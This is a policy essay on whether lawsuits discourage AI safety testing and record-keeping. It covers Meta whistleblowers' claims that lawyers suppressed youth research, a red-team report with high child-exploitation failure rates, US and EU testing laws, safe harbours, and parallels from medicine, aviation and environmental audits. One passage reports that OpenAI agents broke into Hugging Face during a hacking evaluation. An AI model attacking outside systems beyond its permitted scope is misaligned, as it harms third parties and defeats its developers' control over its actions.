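Jason Sattizahn worked as a researcher at Meta from 2018 to 2024, and Cayce Savage led its research on young users of virtual reality (VR) headsets. On September 9, 2025, they testified to a Senate subcommittee. They were among six current and former employees who had given Congress sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents.

*Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn* (2025) alleges that after the leak, researchers studying safety and young people needed a lawyer's approval at every stage of a study. Sattizahn says Meta controlled their topics, questions and methods, halted studies it considered too risky, and softened or erased findings. He also says Meta had recordings and notes destroyed, and used outside contractors to hold reports of harm so that it could claim not to know about them.

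Sattizahn's most useful example is a study of VR users, because it shows both what Meta measured and what it later stopped measuring. In the study, 44% of users reported harm in the previous three weeks, ranging from rudeness to physical sexual advances. Harm in VR caused anxiety or stress for 47% of women and 23% of men. He says Meta then removed all questions about psychological and emotional harm from his research because it considered the answers too risky to know, and told him to describe the harm as an industry-wide problem without singling out Meta. A later survey without those questions would contain no evidence of distress, however many users felt it.

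Savage's team was preparing to lower the minimum age for the headsets from 13 to 10, so it needed to study children aged 10 to 12. In *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (2025), her written answers to senators, she says Meta's lawyers never allowed her to do research with anyone under 13. She turned to public app reviews to find out what kinds of harm children were suffering. Reviews are a poor substitute for interviews, and Meta does not consider them a reliable guide to users' ages.

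### Meta's denials

A Meta spokesperson told Fox News that the claims were "nonsense" and relied on selectively leaked documents. In statements to the Washington Post, quoted by Savage, Meta said its lawyers advise but never edit results, and that research leaders decide which studies to pursue. It said the changes after the leak were meant to keep research accurate and make sure product teams used the findings.

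Sattizahn directly contradicts this in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), where he says that lawyers reviewed and edited the results of almost every report he published after the leak. The two sides may partly be describing the same arrangement. Savage says research managers repeatedly told their staff to defer to the lawyers. If that is right, a manager could formally make each decision but in practice follow a lawyer's advice.

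Meta also pointed out that it had approved nearly 180 studies connected with its VR division since the start of 2022, or about four a month, on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. Neither researcher alleges that Meta stopped such research altogether, but Savage replied that approving a study is not the same as doing it. Meta approved her Project Horton, on how to establish users' ages, but did not carry it out. Meta said it was already developing parental controls and asking users to confirm their birth dates, but Savage says the controls were already public when Meta approved the project. Without a figure for the years before the leak, the total also does not show whether Meta was doing more research or less.

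In the most serious dispute, which concerns Germany, Sattizahn alleges that his team found children in VR facing demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta demanded he erase the evidence. Meta neither confirmed nor disputed this, but said any deletion would have been to comply with laws on collecting information from children under 13 without a parent's consent. The researchers reply that they were interviewing a mother, who had consented, and had collected nothing that identified her child. Neither researcher is a lawyer, but even if Meta read the law correctly, it could presumably have kept the finding in a form that identified nobody.

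The allegations deserve considerable weight because six people gave sworn accounts and supported them with documents. Messages between Meta researchers about their lawyers' advice also led a D.C. judge to apply the crime-fraud exception, although two California judges refused to apply it to the same documents. But Sattizahn and Savage are in open conflict with Meta, and much of their account concerns VR. Sattizahn's written statement mentions AI only as a future product and describes no interference with chatbot tests.

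The June 2025 report is evidence against a decline in testing or recording. Almost four years after the leak, and 18 months after New Mexico sued, Meta was still testing a chatbot for child sexual exploitation and recorded a failure rate of 66.8%. Whatever its lawyers were doing to research on VR, they had not stopped this test or kept the result vague. Meta may treat red-teaming as ordinary engineering and studies of users as a greater legal risk. The report cannot show how Meta behaved after the trial, because Meta wrote it eight months before jurors heard the results.

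A court may still learn about research that a company has destroyed. Sattizahn wrote that once Meta had deleted recordings and notes, knowledge of sensitive problems remained only in the researchers' memories. But lawyers can question researchers under oath. In December 2025, a federal judge in California refused to stop a former Meta researcher from sharing information that the company considered privileged, according to *Meta Can't Block 'Disgruntled' Researcher's Depo Responses* (Eslinger, 2025).

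### Hidden research or no research?

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Zuckerberg the day before the Senate hearing. In 2023 he had asked whether Meta had studied chatbots' social and emotional effects on younger users. Meta replied that October but did not answer the question. Markey (2025) concluded that Meta was either doing the research and hiding the results or not doing it at all. He asked again, and gave Meta until September 29 to provide the studies or explain why it had none.

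In both cases, an outsider sees only that Meta has published no study. Counting publications does not solve the problem. If a company publishes ten safety studies one year and five the next, it may have halved its research, or it may have done 20 studies each year and kept more of them private the second time. It may even have done more research the second year, if a lawyer now holds back anything unflattering.

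Meta had the June 2025 red-teaming report when Markey wrote but kept the results to itself, and the public learned of them only through the trial five months later. The report does not answer Markey's question, because red-team tests count a chatbot's bad answers, and a company could run plenty of them without ever studying how a teenager feels after talking to the chatbot every night for six months.

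Markey also asked whether Meta's red-teamers used the Content Risk Standards. The answer would help show what counted as a failure in the June 2025 report.

### The Los Angeles and Oakland trials

Meta's internal research was also important in the Los Angeles social media addiction trial. Jurors there heard about research on people who used Meta's platforms, not on how its chatbots performed. Meta appealed the verdict in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

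California and three other states brought Meta to trial in federal court in Oakland on August 18, 2026. They accused it of designing Instagram and Facebook to addict children and of hiding the harm. Meta had asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to restrict the states' evidence, and in July she denied all five of its motions. MLex's *Meta loses bid to block evidence from trial against state AGs* (2026) reports that she said one of them would in effect remove all of Meta's internal decision-making and knowledge from the trial and "effectively disembowel the case". Her ruling does not bind other judges, but an AI developer accused of misleading the public would be unwise to expect a more favorable one.

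Arturo Béjar, who had also testified in New Mexico, told the Oakland jury that Instagram had a "don't ask, don't tell" attitude to children under 13. *Instagram took ‘don’t ask, don’t tell’ approach to kids, former engineer testifies* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Béjar's own research had found "tens of thousands" of them. He said Meta had "no goals, no metrics" for detecting suspected under-13s and checking their ages, despite having some of the world's most sophisticated technology for finding fake accounts.

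If Béjar is right, Meta chose not to measure something it could have measured. The threat of a trial need not have been the reason, because federal privacy law already gave companies a motive not to measure it. A general-audience service has extra duties towards a child under 13 once it has actual knowledge of the child's age. In a letter included in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, from Senator Blackburn's office, senators summarised the researchers' claims that Meta's lawyers had blocked research partly to avoid such knowledge.

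Meta settled on August 26, before the Oakland jury reached a verdict, for up to $17 billion over ten years, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's office, 2026). The marketing news site PPC Land (2026) put the maximum at $17.2 billion and reported that Gonzalez Rogers signed the consent judgment the same day. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that about $5 billion of the total depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar restrictions and payments.

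The settlement should lead to more measurement of Meta's products. An independent auditor will have access to raw data, internal documents and staff to check whether Meta is carrying out the terms. If the auditor finds a material weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it, but the auditor's recommendations are otherwise not binding. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Meta also says it will set up an independent research foundation and give it data from users who consent. These arrangements are for social media, and none of the published terms requires Meta to red-team a chatbot.

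The public will probably not see most of the auditor's work. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to treat the audit reports as confidential, so parents could not use the data to judge the platforms. Meta could therefore measure more over the next five years without the public seeing more than it does now.

### Demands on AI developers

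In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to provide information about their companion chatbots, including how they measure, test and monitor possible harm to children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders for a study of the industry, not as part of a lawsuit.

In 2026 the FTC went further and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards, which could easily include test reports. If the FTC finds that either company exaggerated its chatbot's safety, it could use the reports as evidence, as New Mexico did with Meta's.

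California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, involves harm that allegedly occurred during a test, whereas the New Mexico case involved a test that recorded a danger. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state argues that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. California will almost certainly want the evaluation's records, and OpenAI may need them too, to show what precautions it took. A company that kept poor records of such a test would struggle to defend itself.

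### What developers still publish

Developers still publish unflattering results, which plaintiffs' lawyers can read without requesting discovery. OpenAI released its older voice model's poor results on self-harm prompts in July 2026, four months after the New Mexico verdict, and its 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant includes failures on sexual content involving minors.

The voice result is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because OpenAI published it beside a much better one for the replacement model. A company has a commercial reason to publish a bad figure for an old product if it makes the new one look better. Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.1 did somewhat worse than recent models on single harmful requests, which is better evidence of candour because the worse result is for the newer model.

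Neither company's publications can show which tests it ran but left out, or which it decided not to run. A company can also publish more while keeping fewer internal records. Its legal department might, for example, approve a long system card and tell engineers to stop discussing their worries in chat messages. Lawyers in New Mexico made good use of such messages, and no system card would reveal that employees were writing fewer of them.

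Companies also withhold safety information for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The stated reason was competition, or the danger of a race between developers, rather than liability, and readers could not have inferred it from the redactions alone.

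### Evidence from other fields

The closest parallel is cybersecurity, where Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers discouraged written reports and recommendations after data breaches. Their interviews are better evidence of motive than any count of publications, because the people involved explained why they wrote less. The parallel is imperfect because a chatbot developer needs red-team results to finish its product.

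Environmental law offers evidence on whether legal protection makes companies more open. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. In *Coerced Confessions*, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report a violation under this policy if they had immunity from prosecution for it, and also if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. But a facility that reports a leak may have known about it for years, so a rise in reports does not prove that facilities looked harder for violations.

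Both findings make it plausible that AI developers would record less for fear of lawsuits, and that they would disclose more faults if promised leniency. Neither finding shows that developers have changed their practices.

### Why the cause would be hard to identify

If Meta turned out to have run half as many chatbot tests on child safety in the second half of 2026 as a year earlier, the New Mexico trial would be an obvious explanation, but not the only one. Meta had also suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters in January and stopped people from creating new ones in August, so it would have had less to test. It might also have replaced several small tests with one large one, or cut its testing budget.

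Records are even harder to interpret, because a company that shares test results with fewer employees may be worried about a lawsuit, another leak like Haugen's or a competitor. When Meta explained its new rules internally after the leak, in a passage Savage quotes, it mentioned only "the risks that naturally stem from conducting and sharing research" on sensitive topics. That phrase could cover all three worries. In a company where the same lawyers handle leaks, regulators and trials, employees may not know which of these prompted an instruction.

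Researchers could study whether litigation has reduced testing and record-keeping by comparing companies. If it has, both should have fallen most after February 2026 at companies facing consumer protection claims, and in the subjects those claims cover, such as self-harm and sexual conversations with children. Tests of a chatbot's coding ability should have changed much less. A fall across every subject would suggest a smaller budget or greater secrecy in general. Such a study would need internal counts of tests, including unpublished ones, or confidential interviews with the people who run them.

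## Which laws require, reward or protect AI safety testing?

The main US laws on AI testing would not have required Meta to run the tests in the June 2025 report. California and New York require developers to assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Both states' companion chatbot laws require safeguards but not red-teaming. Texas protects developers that find violations by testing, but only under one narrow law, and Colorado has repealed a similar defence. None of these laws keeps test results out of court the way federal law does for hospitals' reviews of their own mistakes.

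### Catastrophic risk laws in California and New York

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the law mainly requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires these companies to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

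New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish and follow their risk frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

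Meta's revenue is well above the threshold, but the chatbots it offered to teenagers would probably have fallen outside both laws. AI Studio launched on Llama 3.1, and Meta has said that training the largest version took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half of the computing threshold. A larger model would not have changed much, because SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encourages self-harm in thousands of separate conversations doesn't meet that definition, however much harm it does in total.

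SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New Mexico's claim under the UPA rests on a similar prohibition, but the UPA covers any subject on which a company might mislead its customers. If a developer's published framework described careful testing for biological weapons, internal records showing that it had skipped the tests could be used against it.

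The reports that companies send to California are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot get them through a records request. But an opponent in a lawsuit could still demand the underlying test records from the developer, because the exemption is not a legal privilege.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a test like Meta's. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to find and reduce systemic risks. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model did.

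The EU published a code of practice in July 2025 to help companies meet these duties. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider other possible systemic risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health and risks from child sexual abuse material. A developer following the code could therefore conclude that it should test for the harms in the June 2025 report, but the developer would make that judgement itself, at least at first.

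Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the AI Act, and it can choose another way to show that it does. The duties began on August 2, 2025, after the report dated June 2025, and providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. So European law did not require those tests either, although it may require similar ones for Meta's newer models.

### Laws on companion chatbots

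California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Meta's AI characters fit this description well. The operator must have a procedure to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide and to refer users at risk to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

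From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. But a chatbot that makes 10,000 referrals a year may be catching nearly every user at risk or missing most of them. A red-team test could help distinguish these cases, because the testers know which of their messages should have led to a referral.

SB 243 gives companies a reason to test their suicide procedures on realistic messages, though it does not require them to. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and a company that has never run such a test will struggle to show that its procedure works. New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts but does not prescribe tests.

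Both laws took effect after the June 2025 report. If they had applied earlier, they would have covered Meta's characters in those two states, but Meta could have complied without producing a failure rate.

### The White House accord

In September 2026, Meta and five other companies signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". They agreed to adopt controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers intend), according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. They also agreed to outside assessments and to have an independent committee of the board review their progress.

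Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that, under the accord, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

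Because Meta signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier AI, an auditor could review the model behind a chatbot used by teenagers, but the published commitments are about controlling powerful models and do not mention teenagers. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a path towards self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing these models unanswered.

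A state could still use the accord indirectly. If Meta told parents that an outside auditor was checking its models, and the auditor had barely started, an attorney general could argue that the statement was misleading. The state would probably also ask for the auditor's findings in discovery.

### The Texas defence

Texas offers developers a safe harbour, which shields a company from some liability if it meets certain conditions. Under the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation of the act's main chapter through testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The protection can also apply if the defendant learns of the violation through feedback from other people, or through an internal review, provided the company doing the review substantially follows a recognised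 framework for managing AI risks.

To use the red-teaming defence, a developer would have to show that it discovered the violation through testing. Dated test records would be the natural proof, so the developer has a reason to keep them.

The wording does not require the developer to have fixed anything, so read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation in March and left it in place until December. A court might resist that reading, since the act's stated purposes include protecting people from known risks. But under a separate provision, the attorney general must give a company 60 days' notice before suing, and cannot sue if the company cures the violation in that time, documents the cure and changes its policies to prevent a repeat.

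A bigger limitation is that most of the act's prohibitions depend on intent. A developer breaks the self-harm rule only if it develops or deploys a system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, but red-teaming mostly finds faults that nobody intended. If poor training leads a chatbot to give dangerous advice to a tester posing as a suicidal user, the tester has found a serious fault but probably no violation, so the developer doesn't need the defence.

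The defence would matter more if one part of a company broke the law and another part found out. Texas prohibits intentionally developing a system that simulates or describes sexual conduct in text while posing as a child. If a product team deliberately built such a system and the company's red-teamers discovered it, the company could argue that its own testing protects it from liability for what the product team did.

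In Texas, after a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand any metrics a company uses to evaluate its AI system, along with the system's known limitations. A failure rate from a red-team test would almost certainly count as such a metric.

The act also bars civil penalties for a system that nobody has deployed. Under Texas law, the dispute between Meta's spokesman and McCoy over whether the product was ever launched could therefore have decided whether Meta owed a penalty. But Meta could owe one only if it had broken one of the act's prohibitions, and the three failure rates alone do not show that it intended any of the harms.

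### Colorado's defence and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 AI law had a better-designed defence. To use it, a developer had to prove that it had discovered and cured a violation as a result of red-teaming, user feedback that it had encouraged, or an internal review (Colorado General Assembly, 2024). It also had to prove that it complied with a recognised risk framework, such as the one published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

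The defence appears never to have been used in court. Colorado postponed the law from February 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the law firm Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged the law, and in April a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). On May 14, 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

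The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) contains no red-teaming defence. Instead, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to cure a violation, if he thinks a cure is possible. The new rule rewards companies for fixing problems but not for looking for them, because it applies equally whether a company found the problem by testing or learned of it from the attorney general's letter.

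The law may even penalise testing. The attorney general can skip the 60-day cure period if he can show that the company knowingly violated the law, and a test report that the company ignored would be good evidence of that. A company that never tested would have a better chance of getting the 60 days. The cure provision expires at the start of 2030.

Colorado's replacement law dropped other provisions along with the defence. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that it removed many important safety and testing requirements. According to the legal news site LawFuel, the removed requirements include mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments.

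Neither version was aimed at a chatbot like Meta's. The 2024 law mainly concerned discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. The replacement covers technology that influences such decisions, but it excludes general chatbots if nobody markets or intends them for that purpose and their terms of use prohibit it.

### Would either defence have helped Meta in New Mexico?

Neither defence would have helped Meta, because each applied only to claims under the state's own AI law. The Colorado legislature expressly limited its 2024 defence to such claims, and under the replacement law, compliance is no defence to claims under other laws. A Colorado developer accused of deceiving parents could not have used the defence against an ordinary consumer protection claim.

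Adding a similar defence to the UPA would not be simple, because red-teaming finds faults in a chatbot, whereas a UPA violation is a misleading statement or omission. Suppose a company tells parents that its chatbot never discusses sex with teenagers, and testing shows that it often does. Repairing the chatbot makes the statement true from then on, but parents who relied on it before the repair were still misled. To cure the violation, the company would have to correct what it told them.

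A useful defence would therefore have to cover both the product and the company's statements about it. For example, New Mexico could excuse a company that took two steps within 60 days of a bad test result: withdrawing or repairing the chatbot, and correcting any public claim that the result contradicted. If Meta never launched the product in the June 2025 report, it would have little to correct unless chatbots already in use had the same fault. The defence would not apply to the much larger part of New Mexico's case that concerned social media.

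### How medicine protects safety records

The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some candid hospital records. A hospital can collect and analyse reports of mistakes and near misses, then send the results to a patient safety organisation, a federally approved outside body that compares reports from many hospitals and gives advice. The act makes this material privileged, so a patient who sues generally cannot obtain it or use it in court.

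The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record, bills or other original records. If a nurse gives a patient ten times the right dose of insulin, the patient's lawyer can still get the chart that shows the dose and question the nurse under oath, but cannot get the hospital's later analysis of why two similar bottles were on the same shelf. The privilege has a narrow exception for evidence of a crime.

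Critics object that such rules can hide a known danger from the people it threatens. In 2004, Florida's voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of hospitals' harmful mistakes. Hospitals later argued that the federal act overrode this right. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a hospital could not use the act to withhold records that state law required it to make.

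If lawmakers copied this system for chatbots, the conversations would remain available, like the medical chart, while an engineer's explanation of what went wrong would be protected. A failure rate would be harder to classify because it summarises what the chatbot did, as a chart does for a patient, but a company produces it specifically to improve safety. Lawmakers would have to address this explicitly, since it would determine whether a jury could see figures like Meta's.

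### How aviation encourages reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace can send NASA an account of what happened. NASA removes identifying details, then adds many of the reports to a public database, where other pilots can learn from the mistakes without finding out who made them.

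The FAA gives pilots a reason to report violations. It may not use a pilot's report to punish that pilot. If it learns of the violation some other way, it can still find the pilot at fault, but it normally imposes no penalty if the pilot reported within ten days, did not act deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. Neither protection covers accidents or crimes.

Airlines run similar programmes with their employees, but protection from the regulator does not automatically extend to lawsuits by passengers' families after a crash. Courts have disagreed about whether the reports are privileged in these lawsuits. One federal court in Florida recognised a limited privilege in 1997, and another in Kentucky refused to do so in 2008.

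NASA's method of removing names from safety reports would be hard to apply to large AI developers. It usually hides who filed a report because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots. Only a handful of companies make the leading chatbots, so a report about romantic characters inside a messaging app would immediately identify Meta. The method might work better for individual engineers, who could report a danger without being identified among their company's many employees.

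### Environmental audits

Beginning with Oregon in 1993, many states passed laws to encourage companies to audit their own compliance with pollution rules. Some of these laws protect the audit report from disclosure, some reduce penalties, and some do both. In Texas, since 1995, a company that audits a factory has been able to keep the report out of civil and administrative cases and avoid penalties for violations it promptly discloses and corrects.

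The protection does not cover measurements that another law requires the company to make, or anything a regulator finds by taking its own samples. A court can also order a company to hand over a report that revealed a violation if the company did not promptly start to correct it. This condition answers much of the criticism of privilege, because a company that ignores a violation can lose the right to keep its report secret.

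The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has opposed audit privileges, arguing that they encourage secrecy and undermine public trust. It prefers to reduce penalties. Under its audit policy, a company must normally report a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60 days. If the company meets all the conditions, the EPA waives the part of the fine based on the violation's seriousness, but can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm do not qualify.

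Chatbot developers would find the deadlines hard to meet. A factory can often replace a leaking valve within 60 days, but retraining a model may take longer, and the new version can fail in new ways. A developer could usually still meet the deadline by withdrawing the feature, as Meta says it did with the product in the June 2025 report.

### Testing for child sexual abuse imagery

Testing an AI model can be a crime if the test produces an image of child sexual abuse. US federal law prohibits knowingly producing or possessing such images. The ban covers computer-generated pictures that look like a real child, and a separate law covers obscene images even if no real child exists. Federal law has no general exception for red-teaming.

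A tester who asks an image generator for abuse material may therefore commit a crime if the request succeeds. A narrow defence to possession covers someone who has fewer than three images and promptly destroys them or reports them to the police. This may help a person who comes across a picture by accident, but it is little use to a company that wants to try 500 prompts. Online services must also report apparent abuse material to the national clearinghouse when they become aware of it.

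These laws cover images, so they create much less risk for someone testing whether a chatbot will flirt in writing. This may be why Meta's staff could test for "child sexual exploitation", though the published figures do not show whether any of the tests involved pictures. Developers of image generators can test indirectly, by checking whether a model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children. If it does both, it may be able to combine them, but the developer cannot confirm this without legal risk.

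UK law creates the same problem, because generating an indecent image of a child counts as making one. In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations to test whether models can generate such images. The government intended to include groups such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images online. The children's charity NSPCC supported the change but argued that testing should be compulsory.

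Authorisation solves a different problem from privilege or a safe harbour. A developer that fears a lawsuit can accept the risk and test anyway, but few employees will risk prison to run a safety test. A narrow permission, with rules on who may test and how they must store and destroy the images, would make useful tests possible without excusing a company that releases a dangerous model.

### Three designs for AI

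Lawmakers who want more chatbot testing could protect test records, protect companies that fix the problems they find, or require companies to report their results, though each approach has a different weakness.

| Design | Testing | Fixing | Public knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege for test records | Encourages it by removing the fear of a damaging exhibit | Weak pressure, since victims may be unable to prove the company knew | Lowest |
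| Safe harbour for faults found and fixed | Encourages it when repairs are affordable | Strongest pressure | Low, unless disclosure is a condition |
| Compulsory reporting | May discourage it, unless testing is compulsory too | Depends on what regulators and customers do with the results | Highest |

Privilege is the easiest for companies to rely on, because they know in advance that a jury will not see the record. But it protects a company that ignores a bad result as fully as one that withdraws the product, unless lawmakers add a condition like the one in Texas's environmental law. If privilege had covered the June 2025 report, New Mexico's jurors would not have heard the three failure rates, whether or not Meta had launched the chatbot.

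A safe harbour would have protected Meta if it tested the chatbot and did not release it to the public, but not if it knowingly left the faults in a product that teenagers were using. To claim protection, Meta would have had to prove which of these happened, and the public might then have learned the product's name. In the worked model, a safe harbour removes the penalty for having a record but keeps the heavier penalty for releasing a known fault. It helps less when the repair is very expensive, because a company may still prefer not to find out about the fault.

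A law requiring companies to report their safety test results would have given a regulator Meta's figures in 2025, without a lawsuit. But if companies have to report only the tests they choose to run, they can avoid a bad report by running fewer or easier tests. The law would also have to require testing and specify some of the prompts, keeping some of those secret so that developers could not train their chatbots to pass.

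The best arrangement for chatbots used by teenagers would probably combine mandatory testing and reporting with a safe harbour. Companies would test before release and after major changes, and report the failure rates with enough detail to interpret them. A company that repaired or withdrew a faulty chatbot by a deadline, and corrected any misleading statements, would avoid civil penalties for that fault. Injured users could still sue for compensation. Engineers' discussions of the causes could remain confidential as long as the company acted on them. This would cost more than a privilege because the regulator would need staff who could tell a hard test from an easy one.
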